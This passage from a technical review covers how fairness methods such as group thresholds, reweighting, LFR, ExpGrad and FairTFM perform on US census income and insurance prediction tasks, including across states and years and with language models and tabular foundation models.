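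*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports a contrary result for a new in-processing penalty on Adult. The new method was three points more accurate than postprocessing (83.3% against 80.3%) at nearly the same level of fairness, with error-rate gaps of 2.3 and 2.1 points. But it also ranked people much better, at 90.2% against 84.4% on the measure used in *ABCFair*. The difference could therefore come from better underlying scores, or from measuring the ranking after thresholds had removed detail. Unprocessing the new model and applying thresholds to its own scores would help settle the question.

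Few researchers check whether a new method beats well-tuned thresholds on an equally good model. Researchers still compare most new methods with a small set of baselines from 2016 to 2019, as Defrance and colleagues note in *BiMi Sheets*. A new method can beat all of those baselines without beating the thresholds.

### Other goals and missing attributes

Cruz and Hardt's result concerns equal error rates and doesn't establish whether a developer should want them. Other goals, such as predictive parity, may require other rules. Predictive parity means that a positive prediction is equally reliable in every group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) summarizes proofs that the best rule for this goal can give positive predictions only to the members of a group who score below a threshold. A developer would have trouble justifying that to the members who score above it.

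Postprocessing can still serve such goals. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) applies it to California's income data so that both positive and negative predictions are about equally reliable for men and women. Across 100 random splits of the data, the average differences were below half a percentage point. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) uses postprocessing on ACSIncome to limit several gaps at once and loosens the limits slightly when no rule can satisfy all of them.

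Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, judge fairness by how much of the achievable improvement over a simple guess each group gets, rather than by equal rates. They predicted income from age for white and non-white workers in North Dakota. A standard method that minimizes the worst group's shortfall gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement but made predictions for white workers worse than the simple guess. Their method gave each group 57%. Group thresholds address a different problem, so the results from the 11,000 models don't apply here.

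The most practical limit of group thresholds is that they require each person's protected attribute at the moment of decision. A company may not have it, or the law may forbid using it. A lender that approved applicants of one race at a lower score than others would treat them differently because of race, even if it aimed to equalize errors. Many in-processing methods, including ExpGrad and FairGBM, need the attribute only during training, which makes them more attractive in these cases.

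*CAFP* (2026) proposes a postprocessing method that also avoids the requirement. It runs the model twice for each person, once with each value of the protected attribute, and averages the two predictions. This removes the attribute's direct effect on the prediction but doesn't guarantee equal error rates, because features such as occupation can still carry information about the group.

Accuracy can mislead if the labels are biased. Defrance and colleagues tested this on data from 856 students, which included people's guesses about each student's school performance as well as the actual outcomes. They trained models on the guesses. Methods with a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness when judged against the guesses did worse when judged against the outcomes. The dataset is small and unrelated to the census, but the result shows why the method that best matches recorded labels may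 not best match the truth.

### Why more data did not close the gap

A developer might hope to avoid these trade-offs by collecting more data. Ding and colleagues compared gradient boosting on their reconstruction of Adult with the same type of model on the much larger ACSIncome:

| | 1994 data | 2018 data |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49,531 | 1,599,229 |
| Accuracy | 86.4% | 80.8% |
| True positive rate, white people | 58.0% | 66.5% |
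| True positive rate, Black people | 46.5% | 51.7% |
| Difference | 11.5 points | 14.8 points |

The newer model found a larger share of high earners in both groups, but the improvement was greater for white people. With 32 times as much data, the gap between the groups grew by 3.3 points.

More records help a model estimate probabilities, but they don't add information about each person. Suppose two people match on every feature, including age, occupation, education and hours, but one earns $45,000 and the other $55,000. Extra data can show that 40% of such people earn over $50,000, but not which ones, so a model with a threshold of 0.5 will still miss every high earner among them. High earners in a group with a lower base rate are more likely to share their features mostly with low earners, so the model tends to miss more of them.

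Ding and colleagues contrast this with face recognition. After researchers found that commercial systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women, IBM retrained its system on more diverse images and reported a tenfold drop in errors for that group. Better training can push errors toward zero for everyone when a clear photograph usually contains enough information to classify the face, but a survey record often doesn't contain enough to determine someone's income.

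The comparison between 1994 and 2018 doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size, because the features also differ and inflation had made $50,000 a much less exceptional income by 2018. These changes could have widened the gap even if the extra data narrowed it. A better test would train models on increasingly large samples from the same year. The theoretical point doesn't depend on this comparison, since more records can't supply information that the features lack.

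Better features could improve accuracy even where adding more records can't. Hardt and colleagues argue that equalized odds gives developers a reason to collect better information about the group with the least informative scores, because that group limits accuracy for everyone. Researchers using the ACS tasks can add other columns from the survey, but they can't ask its respondents new questions.

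## Do results hold from one state or year to another?

Results on the ACS tasks often change from one state to another. A fairness method that works well in one state may do almost nothing in another, and a model adjusted to be fair in one place may not be fair elsewhere. Between 2014 and 2018, results changed less from year to year than from state to state, but there are good reasons to doubt that this continued after 2018.

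### The same methods in different states

Ding and colleagues trained a separate gradient boosting model on each state's ACSIncome data and applied fairness methods aimed at demographic parity by race. Learning fair representations (LFR), which rewrites the features before training, reduced the demographic parity gap by 10 percentage points in some states and by almost nothing in others. In Hawaii it barely changed the gap or the accuracy. Group-specific thresholds lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point in some states and by close to 5 in others.

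Part of this variation probably comes from the relative sizes of the groups. A developer can close a gap by changing decisions only for the smaller group. If Black people make up 3% of a state's sample and the gap is 20 points, the developer has to change decisions for 20% of them, or 0.6% of the whole sample, so accuracy can fall by at most 0.6 points. If they make up 30% of the sample, closing the same gap requires changing 6% of all decisions, and accuracy can fall by up to 6 points. A small loss of accuracy in Maine, where few people are Black, is therefore no evidence that the loss would be small in Georgia.

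Ding and colleagues also took models trained in one state and tested them on the 49 others. Accuracy and the demographic parity gap both varied a lot, and either could get better or worse. A model whose thresholds produced parity in its training state could lose it in another, because the developer chose those thresholds to fit the training state's scores. If the model's scores for Black workers are typically lower in the new state, the same threshold gives a smaller share of them a positive prediction.

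### How much of the variation is chance?

Groups are smaller in small states, which makes their rates less reliable. Suppose a model gives positive predictions to 30% of a group. If the group has 60 people, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 42%. With 6,000 people, the margin is about 1 point.

True positive rates are even noisier. If 18 of the 60 people are high earners and the model finds half of them, the margin of error is 23 percentage points.

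Chance also makes states look more different than they are. If 50 states each had 60 people from the group and a true rate of 30%, the highest and lowest observed rates would typically be about 27 points apart, and a ranking of the states would reflect only chance. A researcher who compares states should report the group sizes and margins of error. The results for LFR and thresholds are somewhat more reliable than this example suggests, because comparing the same people before and after an adjustment cancels part of the noise.

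Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, make the same point about ratios. If one group's true positive rate is 0.85 times another's, that may be a serious problem in a sample of 10,000 people, but a perfectly fair classifier could easily produce the same ratio in a sample of 50.

Using the five-year file would increase the sample from 60 people to roughly 300 and cut the margin of error from 12 points to 5, but the result would describe a five-year average. Both margins assume a simple random sample, which the ACS is not.

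### One national model or one for each state?

A developer who wants a fair model for the whole country has to decide whether to apply the fairness method nationally or state by state. Ding and colleagues compared the two options on ACSIncome. They trained and adjusted one model on national data, then did the same separately in every state and combined the results. They measured the racial gap in predictions as the share of white people predicted to be high earners minus the share of Black people predicted to be high earners.

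| | National: accuracy | National: gap | By state: accuracy | By state: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| LFR | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
| Group thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

With thresholds, separate state models were about 1 point more accurate than the national model, and parity still held nationally to within a point. The improvement came from the underlying models, which were already 1.1 points more accurate before any adjustment. Thresholds lowered accuracy by about the same amount in both cases, 2.5 points in the national model and 2.6 in the state models. ACSIncome has no column for the state, so the national model can't account for the same job paying more in some places than in others. Adding that column might bring much of the same benefit.

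LFR improved more when applied state by state. It removed 2.9 points of the gap instead of 1.1, though most of the gap remained in both cases.

The two options can also conflict over what counts as fair. In this invented example, a model gives both groups the same rate of positive predictions within each state:

| | White people | Black people | Predicted positive, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
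| State 1 | 800 | 200 | 40% |
| State 2 | 500 | 500 | 20% |

Across both states, 420 of 1,300 white people get a positive prediction (32.3%), against 180 of 700 Black people (25.7%). The national gap is 6.6 points even though neither state has a gap, because a larger share of Black people than of white people live in the state with the lower rate. A developer could remove the national gap by favoring Black people within the states, but then neither state would have parity. This conflict was small in the real data, where the combined gap was only 0.6 points and Black people had the higher rate.

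Separate thresholds by state also mean that two people of the same race with identical scores may get different answers because they live in different states. A state agency has no reason to care about this, but a national lender might. Ding and colleagues point out that researchers rarely acknowledge the choice and offer little guidance on it.

### Two kinds of difference between states

A model can fail in a new state for two reasons. In an X-shift, the mix of people differs, but people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label. In a Y|X-shift, that chance differs. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, use the more common names covariate shift and concept shift, and add that nearly all real shifts are mixtures of the two.

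Maryland and Mississippi illustrate an X-shift. Many Black workers in Maryland have government or professional jobs, while fewer do in Mississippi. Even if every job paid the same in both states, a model would give positive predictions to a larger share of Black workers in Maryland than in Mississippi.

California and Texas illustrate a Y|X-shift in ACSPublicCoverage. California expanded Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, to cover most poor adults, but Texas did not. A childless 30-year-old with very little income is therefore much more likely to have public insurance in California than an otherwise identical person in Texas.

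A Y|X-shift can't change a fixed model's demographic parity gap, because the model's predictions depend only on the features and the gap ignores the labels. So when a fixed income model had different demographic parity gaps in different states, the cause had to be an X-shift or chance. Both kinds of shift can change accuracy, the equal opportunity gap and the equalized odds gap, because these measures use the labels.

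A developer can detect an X-shift by comparing only the features of people in the two states, but detecting a Y|X-shift also requires labels from the new state, which the developer may not have.

### A California income model elsewhere

California is a popular training state because its sample is so large. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, trained a model on half of California's 2019 records to predict income in dollars and applied it to four other states. It overestimated the average income in all of them:

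| State | Overestimate of average income |
|---|---|
| Alabama | 29% |
| Oregon | 23% |
| Texas | 14% |
| Massachusetts | 8% |

A state's distance from California was a poor predictor of its error. Oregon, which borders California, had the second-largest error, while Massachusetts, on the other side of the country, had the smallest.

An X-shift alone would not produce these errors in a good model. If the model predicts the right average income for every kind of person, its average prediction will also be right in any state where those kinds of people earn the same. So either people in Alabama earn less than similar people in California, or the model's predictions were wrong for kinds of people who are rare in California. Lower pay is more likely, because all four errors go in the same direction.

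Skalnes and Oberst were not studying fairness. Their aim was to estimate a state's average income cheaply, by asking a small number of residents about their actual incomes and using the answers to correct the model:

estimated average = average prediction for everyone + average of (actual income − predicted income) in the sample

In an invented example, the model predicts an average income of $58,000, but the sampled people earn an average of $13,000 less than predicted, so the estimate is $45,000. The tested method also weights the sample, because it deliberately includes more people whose incomes are hard to predict. With samples of 100 to 1,000 people, this reduced the typical error by 15% in every state compared with choosing people at random. A model that is badly wrong about Alabama can therefore still be useful there if someone collects the actual incomes of a few hundred people.

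Losses look much smaller than 29% in studies that only predict whether income is above a threshold. Gardner and colleagues tested models on 15 tasks, each with its own shift. In one task, models predicted whether employed adults earn at least $56,000, and accuracy fell by only 1.25 points when they were tested in a different region of the country from their training data. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points when predicting which households with children received food stamps. The losses are small partly because most errors in dollars don't change a yes-or-no label. For example, overestimating a $25,000 income by 29% gives about $32,000, which is still below the $56,000 threshold.

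A small loss of accuracy is also weak evidence about fairness, because the people whose predictions change may mostly belong to one group. Accuracy can fall more when a model is tested on a different group than when it is tested in a different place. In a task similar to ACSPublicCoverage, where training and test data differed in disability status instead of region, accuracy fell by 14.5 points. Part of the drop may occur because insurance is harder to predict for one of the groups.

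The best warning sign in this study was a change in the share of positive labels. That change and a model's accuracy on familiar data together accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy on new data across all the tasks and 19 types of model. None of the methods designed to resist shifts consistently beat ordinary ones.

### Do fairness methods survive the move?

Dentcheva and Tian tested whether results hold across states, using ACSPublicCoverage. They trained linear classifiers on 20,000 Californians, tested them on 5,000 people from each of eight states including California, and repeated the experiment 100 times. They measured fairness as the lowest true positive rate among five racial groups divided by the highest, so 1 means the rates are equal. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is high when a model identifies most of the positives with few false alarms.

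They compared an ordinary classifier with several fairness methods. One was the reductions approach (the family that includes ExpGrad), set to equalize true positive rates. Another was their own method, CNACR, which adds a training penalty when errors are worse for one group than for another.

| | California | Massachusetts | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratio of true positive rates** | | | |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
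| Reductions | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| CNACR | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| **F1 score** | | | |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Reductions | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| CNACR | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

Reductions made the classifier fairer in California but less fair in Massachusetts. This was not just noise. In each of the 100 runs, Dentcheva and Tian tested statistically whether the five groups' true positive rates were equal. Reductions cut the number of runs that failed this test from 21 to 6 in California but raised it from 6 to 35 in Massachusetts.

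The ratios, even one near 0.75, exaggerate how unequal the ordinary classifier is, because with five groups, some of them small, the lowest rate is often low by chance. Across all eight states, the classifier failed only 11% of these tests, and about 5% would fail by chance if the rates were equal. The ratios still work for comparing methods on the same people.

CNACR improved the ratio in every state, so some fairness gains do hold across states. Its predictive performance was less consistent, with the best F1 score in five states and the worst in Texas, Florida and Georgia, where it lost 0.02 to 0.04. Dentcheva and Tian note that public coverage is much less common in those three states. Unlike the other five, these states had not expanded Medicaid in the years that the standard ACS tasks cover, so a Y|X-shift is a natural explanation.

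Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, ran a similar experiment on ACSIncome. They trained models on data from 80,000 Californians and tested them on 11 states they had not used to choose any settings. The populations of those states were between 68% and 95% white. No model took race as an input when making predictions, so the experiment doesn't cover group-specific thresholds.

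Their own method, STABLE, starts from a simple fact. If a model gives positive predictions to a share r₀ of non-white people and r₁ of white people, and white people are a fraction π of the population, then

overall share predicted positive = r₀ + π × (r₁ − r₀)

If a model gives positive predictions to 40% of non-white people and 80% of white people, its overall share of positive predictions rises in a straight line from 40% in an entirely non-white population to 80% in an entirely white one. The slope of this line is the demographic parity gap. If the gap is zero, the racial mix doesn't affect the overall share. STABLE trains 30 models on versions of the data with different racial mixes, then combines their predictions so that the overall share stays near a chosen target whatever the mix.

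Every fairness method had to keep the gap to about 1 point on the California data. The table gives averages for the 11 new states. Drift is the largest difference in any state between the share predicted positive and the target.

| | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 75.1% | 12.2 points | 3.2 points |
| ExpGrad | 76.0% | 7.9 points | 5.5 points |
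| Postprocessing without race | 75.3% | 4.0 points | 6.9 points |
| STABLE | 76.4% | 5.2 points | 1.5 points |
| Shifty | 65.1% | 0.6 points | 40.3 points |

ExpGrad, postprocessing and STABLE all reduced the gap in the new states, but on average it was still 3 to 7 points larger than the 1 point expected from California's data. Shifty, a method built to guarantee fairness when a population's makeup changes, kept the gap below 1 point but lost 10 points of accuracy. Its very large drift suggests that it gave almost everyone the same answer.

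In the new states, the other methods were slightly more accurate than the ordinary model, which is surprising given how much parity usually reduces accuracy. This may be because the constraint made the models rely less on patterns specific to California. All of them were logistic regressions, however, and a stronger model might behave differently.

Minimizing drift is a questionable goal. A larger share of people earn over $50,000 in some states than in others, so a good income model should give a larger share of positive predictions in those states. Low drift makes sense for a program that can accept only a fixed share of applicants, but much less sense when the aim is to identify high earners.

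### Can reweighting fix the problem?

The standard correction for an X-shift is to reweight the training data. If teachers are 2% of workers in the old state and 4% in the new one, each teacher's record counts double. More generally, the weight for each kind of person is

weight = share of that kind in the new state ÷ share in the old state

*Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (Jin and Rothenhäusler, 2026) tested this correction on pairs of states. It estimated the share of people in one state earning over $50,000, using only that state's features and another state's full records. Two reweighting methods made large errors, especially for Missouri, North Carolina and Tennessee. The paper's own methods, which treat part of the difference between states as random and don't try to correct for that part by reweighting, were more accurate. Even so, their 95% intervals missed the true share too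 often for several states, including California and New York.

A Y|X-shift would explain the errors that remain after reweighting, since reweighting Californian teachers can't show what teachers earn in Tennessee. Unstable weights could also explain them. Suppose a group makes up 1 in 1,000 people in the old state and 1 in 50 in the new one. A sample of 10,000 from the old state would include about ten people from that group, each with a weight of 20, so the estimate for 2% of the new state's population would depend on about ten records.

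The income overestimates, the losses in states without expanded Medicaid and the failure of reweighting suggest that Y|X-shift is the larger problem for accuracy on these two tasks. But none of these experiments measures exactly how much of a loss comes from each kind of shift, so they don't show which kind causes more loss across the ACS data as a whole.

Choosing better training data may be more effective than reweighting. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Data quality or data quantity?*, predicted incomes across the United States using a limited number of records from California, Pennsylvania, New York, Florida and Texas. Training on any one state worked poorly. An equal mix of all five worked better, and a mix chosen by their method worked better still.

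Their method also ranks possible sources before anyone collects income data. For each feature, it calculates how far the averages in the target population and the new source differ from the average in the existing data. The score is the squared correlation between these two sets of differences. It is high when the new source differs from the existing data in the same direction as the target does. In one test, the target was California and the existing data had only 30 Californians. Adding 1,000 people from New York or New Jersey scored higher than adding 1,000 from Pennsylvania or Ohio, and the resulting prediction errors were consistent with this ranking.

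This works only if states with similar people also have similar relationships between features and income. The agreement suggests that they often do. The approach wouldn't help with a difference in law that doesn't show up in the features, such as the one over Medicaid. Zhang and Rothenhäusler measured only prediction error, so a source that improves accuracy might still widen a gap between groups.

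### A limit on how far a gap can move

A developer may want a guarantee before using a model somewhere new. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, ask how large a fairness gap could become if each group's data changes by no more than a stated amount. Instead of predicting the change, they look for the worst one within that limit. If the gap can't grow faster than a known rate, the answer has a simple form:

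gap in the new population ≤ gap in the old population + L_A × B_A + L_B × B_B

B_A and B_B are the largest changes the developer allows for in groups A and B. L_A and L_B are the fastest rates at which the gap can grow as each group changes.

These rates are easy to find for demographic parity in a case called label shift. Here the share of high earners in a group changes, but high earners still look like high earners and everyone else still looks like everyone else. The true and false positive rates then stay the same. If p is the group's share of high earners,

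share predicted positive = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

so each extra point of p adds (TPR − FPR) points to the share. Suppose these rates are 70% and 13% in group A and 56% and 5% in group B, and the gap is 18 points. If the share of high earners could change by up to 5 points in either group, the gap could grow by at most 0.57 × 5 + 0.51 × 5 = 5.4 points, to about 23. The equalized odds gap would not change at all.

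Chen and colleagues compared their bounds with Census Bureau data and found them usable even when such assumptions held only approximately. In practice, the limits are hard to choose. A developer who has no labels from Alabama can measure how its people differ from Californians, but has to guess how differently they are paid. The guarantee no longer applies if the guess is too low, while a very cautious guess may make the bound so wide that it rules out almost any use of the model.

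### From 2014 to 2018, and after

Results seemed to hold better across years than across states. Ding and colleagues trained national models on ACSIncome data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy declined slightly, but the demographic parity gap stayed almost constant. This was true of the ordinary model and of models adjusted by LFR, ExpGrad or thresholds, so a model that satisfied parity in 2014 still did in 2018.

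Ding and colleagues found this stability somewhat surprising, but the definition of demographic parity explains much of it. A fixed model's demographic parity gap can change only if people's features change, and the ages, jobs and education of an entire country change slowly. Wages, however, rise every year, which affects accuracy immediately. This can't be the whole explanation, since Ding and colleagues report similar results for other fairness measures.

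Chen and colleagues found less stability within states. When they applied models trained on individual states' 2014 data to 2018 records, the gap could grow while accuracy fell. Both findings can hold because a gap that widens in some states and narrows in others can leave the national figure unchanged. Smaller state samples also add noise. A state agency should give more weight to the warning in the state results than to the stable national figure.

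Both experiments end in 2018, before the pandemic changed how people work and before prices rose quickly. Consumer prices in the United States rose by about 6% from 2014 to 2018 and by about 25% from 2018 to 2024, while the ACSIncome threshold stayed at $50,000. A person who earned $42,000 in 2018 earned about $52,500 in 2024 if their pay kept up with prices. Their occupation, education and working hours may be the same, but their label changes from low earner to high earner. Inflation under a fixed threshold therefore causes a Y|X-shift, and there was little inflation in the years that Ding and colleagues tested.

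A model trained in 2018 would miss many of these new high earners in 2024. Its demographic parity gap might hardly change, but its true positive rate would fall, especially in whichever group had more people earning between $40,000 and $50,000 in 2018. The equal opportunity gap could then change considerably.

Retraining on 2024 data avoids the outdated predictions but changes the task. About 37% of people in the 2018 data earned over $50,000. As pay rises, that share moves closer to half, and in the experiment with 1994 incomes, closing a gap reduced accuracy most when the threshold was near the median. Measurements on 2018 data may therefore understate the loss of accuracy in later years. To separate inflation from other changes, a researcher could convert the codes that have changed since 2018 and test a model trained on 2018 data on the 2024 records twice, once with the threshold at $50,000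 and once at about $62,500.

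## How are language models and tabular foundation models tested on the survey?

The models described so far learned each task from thousands of labeled survey records. Two newer kinds of model can attempt a task without that training. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can estimate a person's chance of a high income from a written description, using what it learned from ordinary text. A tabular foundation model trains on many tables, then predicts from labeled examples that the user supplies with the question. In 2024, language models ranked people by income fairly well, but their probability estimates were badly calibrated. Tabular foundation models are more accurate than gradient boosting with default settings, and their gaps between groups are about as large as gradient boosting's.

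### From a record to a question

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) introduced folktexts, a package that turns the five ACS tasks into text. For each person, it writes a prompt in three parts. The first part explains that the person answered a survey of US residents in 2018, because the same job and education imply different incomes in other years and countries. The second lists the person's features in words, using the Census Bureau's codebook to translate each code. The third asks a question adapted from the survey's questionnaire, with two possible answers.

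This invented record follows the same pattern, in slightly different words:

> This person took part in a 2018 survey of US residents.
> - Age: 50 years old
> - Sex: male
> - Race: Black
> - Education: bachelor's degree
> - Occupation: registered nurse
> - Usual hours: 40 a week
>
> How much did this person earn in the past year?
> A. Less than $50,000
> B. More than $50,000

The full version has all ten ACSIncome features. Writing them out gives the model "registered nurse" instead of a four-digit code that looks like a quantity.

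A language model produces text by giving every possible next word or symbol a probability. Folktexts doesn't wait for a written answer, but reads the probabilities of the two letters and turns them into a risk score:

score = P(letter for "more") ÷ [P(letter for "more") + P(letter for "less")]

If B has a probability of 45% and A has 30%, the score is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. Language models tend to favor one position in a list, so the package prompts the model again with the answers swapped. If the second score is 0.5, the final score is the average, 0.55.

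The package can also prompt the model to state the probability that the person earns more than $50,000, and use that number as the score.

### What language models scored in 2024

Cruz and colleagues tested 17 language models on 160,000 records without giving them any labeled examples. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression and XGBoost, a popular version of gradient boosting, on 1.5 million other records. They measured ranking, as *ABCFair* did, by how often a high earner gets a higher score than a low earner. This measure is called the AUC, and random scores have an AUC of 50%. To measure calibration, they sorted people into ten bands by score:

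calibration error = sum over bands of (share of people in the band × | average score − share who are high earners |)

If half of all people get scores near 0.9 but only 70% of that half are high earners, that score band adds 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percentage points, to the error.

| | AUC (A or B) | Calibration error (A or B) | Accuracy (A or B) | AUC (number) | Calibration error (number) | Accuracy (number) |
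|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 24 points | 74% | 83% | 5 points | 78% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, tuned | 86% | 16 points | 78% | 84% | 10 points | 76% |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 86% | 27 points | 69% | 84% | 25 points | 67% |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 86% | 20 points | 70% | 82% | 27 points | 54% |
| Logistic regression | 79% | 3 points | 74% | – | – | – |
| XGBoost | 90% | 0 points | 82% | – | – | – |

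Most of the language models ranked people better than logistic regression did, but with lettered answers only three of the 17 beat it on accuracy. Their scores were often too high or too low for a threshold of 0.5. In the worst cases, two small models classified everyone as a high earner and were right 37% of the time. A developer can reduce this problem by choosing the threshold from a few labeled records, which folktexts allows.

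The errors differed between base models, which have only learned to continue text, and tuned models, which have also been trained to follow instructions. With lettered answers, base models gave most people scores near 0.5, while tuned models often gave scores near 0 or 1. The two versions of Llama 3 70B had the same AUC, but the base version was underconfident by 7 points on average and the tuned version overconfident by 22. Asking for a number made most tuned models better calibrated but slightly lowered AUC, probably in part because the models kept writing the same few numbers, which left many people with tied scores.

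The survey shows this overconfidence more clearly than an ordinary quiz would, because a quiz question has one correct answer and a model that knows it should be certain. Ten facts about a person don't determine their income, so even a perfect model would have to give many people scores in the middle.

Performance also varied by task. On ACSMobility, no language model had an AUC above 58%, compared with 61% for logistic regression and 74% for XGBoost. On ACSTravelTime, most of the language models beat logistic regression. Cruz and colleagues conclude that a developer will probably always need some labeled records to check a model, even though the main attraction of a language model is that it can work without labels. These figures are from 2024 and are not a guide to current systems, because much stronger language models have appeared since.

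### Differences between racial groups

The tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B had the largest racial difference in calibration. Among people with the same actual chance of a high income, it scored Black people 17 points lower on average than Asian people. For the tuned version of Yi 34B, the difference was 13 points. A single threshold would therefore be harder for a Black applicant to reach than for an equally qualified Asian applicant. Most other models had much smaller differences.

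Race itself had little influence on the scores. When Cruz and colleagues shuffled one feature at a time among the records, shuffling race reduced the AUC least. They suggest that part of the bias comes from how the scores are spread out. Suppose 40% of group A and 25% of group B are high earners, and a model gives everyone a score of 0.5. The model overestimates the share of high earners by 10 points in group A and 25 in group B, although it ignores group membership. Base models, whose scores bunch in the middle, overestimated this share more for Black people than for white or Asian people. Tuned models push scores toward the extremes, which favors groups with more high earners, and they had the opposite bias.

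Removing race from the prompt would therefore probably do little to fix the problem. Adjusting the scores separately for each group could help, but requires labeled records for every group. The study measured calibration by group rather than the three standard gaps, so its results can't be compared directly with those for other fairness methods.

### Text descriptions and new states

Some language models can also turn a description of a person into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A small neural network can then learn to predict the label from the embedding instead of from the survey's codes.

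*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether LLM embeddings help when a classifier trained in one state is used in another. The researchers used ACSIncome, ACSMobility and ACSPublicCoverage. For each task, they trained on each of 51 places and tested on the other 50, giving 2,550 pairs per task and 7,650 in all. Each test used 20,000 records from the training state and 20,000 from the new one. They compared 22 methods by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for positive and negative labels.

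They also estimated how much of the loss in each move came from each kind of shift, which the experiments in the previous section did not measure. Most of the loss came from Y|X-shift. This supports the suspicion that differences between states in pay and law matter more than differences in who lives there.

Across the 500 pairs with the largest Y|X-shifts, embeddings raised the network's macro F1 by 2.4 points on ACSIncome and 9.9 on ACSMobility, but lowered it on ACSPublicCoverage. Zeng and colleagues then continued training the network on 32 labeled records from the new state. On ACSPublicCoverage, this added 5.4 points across those 500 pairs, enough to beat XGBoost by 2.2, but only 1.2 points across all 2,550. The local records therefore helped most where the relationship between features and label had changed most.

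The paper's headline figures are more favorable to embeddings, but they count only pairs in which the best method led the runner-up by more than one point. Among those pairs, embeddings were the best method in 85% of cases for income, 78% for mobility and 45% for public coverage. With the extra 32 records, these shares rose to 86%, 86% and 56%.

All the methods, including those described as having no adaptation, used 32 labeled records from the new state to choose their settings. To check that the improvement didn't come simply from having more labels, Zeng and colleagues gave the embedding method 64 records and compared using half for training with using all 64 to choose settings. Using half for training worked clearly better on two of the tasks, but only slightly better on ACSIncome.

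Adding an embedding of Wikipedia's description of each state's economy raised macro F1 by 1.4 points on ACSPublicCoverage after the extra training but reduced performance on ACSMobility. The study did not measure gaps between groups, so the improvements may have gone mostly to some groups.

### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model works only with tables. Its developers train it on many prediction problems, each with its own columns and labels. To use it on ACSIncome, a researcher gives it several thousand labeled records along with the unlabeled records to predict. The model returns a score for each unlabeled record in one pass, without changing its parameters, the numbers it learned in training.

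The tabular foundation model TabPFN-3 compares each new person with the labeled examples and gives every example a weight, as Kim, Jo and Chae explain in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026). The weights add up to 1, and the score is the total weight on examples with a positive label. If the positive label is high income and high earners receive 70% of the weight, the score is 0.7. TabPFN-3 needs examples of people with the same occupation code but, unlike a language model, doesn't need the meaning of a job title such as "nurse".

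### Building fairness into the training

Most fairness methods that act during training don't fit these models, because the user never trains them. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, therefore put the fairness goal into the original training. Their model, FairTFM, learned from 300,000 artificial tables, each with 150 rows and six features. For each table, the training went as follows:

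1. A program picked one column at random to serve as the protected attribute and removed it from the features. If the column held a continuous quantity, the program cut it into groups.
2. The model received some rows with their labels and protected attributes, and other rows with both hidden.
3. One part of the model predicted the hidden labels. A second part tried to guess the hidden protected attributes from the model's internal description of each row.
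4. The second part learned to guess better, while the rest of the model learned to make guessing harder.

The shared part of the model therefore tries to minimize

error in predicting labels − λ × error in guessing the protected attribute

where λ sets how much fairness counts. The idea resembles adversarial debiasing, the method that gave erratic results in the comparison by Han and colleagues. The difference is that FairTFM practices with a new protected attribute in every table, so it can later handle one that a user chooses. A bank would mark sex as the protected attribute in its labeled examples and wouldn't need to know the sex of new applicants. Group-specific thresholds do require that information.

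Kenfack and colleagues tested FairTFM on all five ACS tasks in eight states, with sex, race and age as protected attributes, for a total of 120 combinations. These are the averages:

| | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 77.0% | 12.1 points | 9.8 points | 14.5 points |
| XGBoost | 74.4% | 11.6 points | 9.7 points | 14.4 points |
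| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 10.7 points | 9.4 points | 13.4 points |
| FairPFN | 69.0% | 4.3 points | 6.9 points | 7.8 points |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 7.7 points | 6.5 points | 9.8 points |
| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 71.1% | 6.3 points | 5.1 points | 7.6 points |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 5.9 points | 2.5 points | 7.2 points |

FairPFN, an earlier tabular model trained for a causal definition of fairness, had the smallest demographic parity gap in the table but the lowest AUC. It has no setting like λ.

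Kenfack and colleagues report that FairTFM loses 2–11% in accuracy, but the 2% is relative to XGBoost. Relative to TabPFN-2.5, the most suitable comparison, the loss is 5.3–10.6%, or about 4 to 8 percentage points. With λ at 0.7, much of that loss probably comes from FairTFM's small size. On ten of the tasks, its accuracy was similar to that of a model with the same design and training but no fairness goal.

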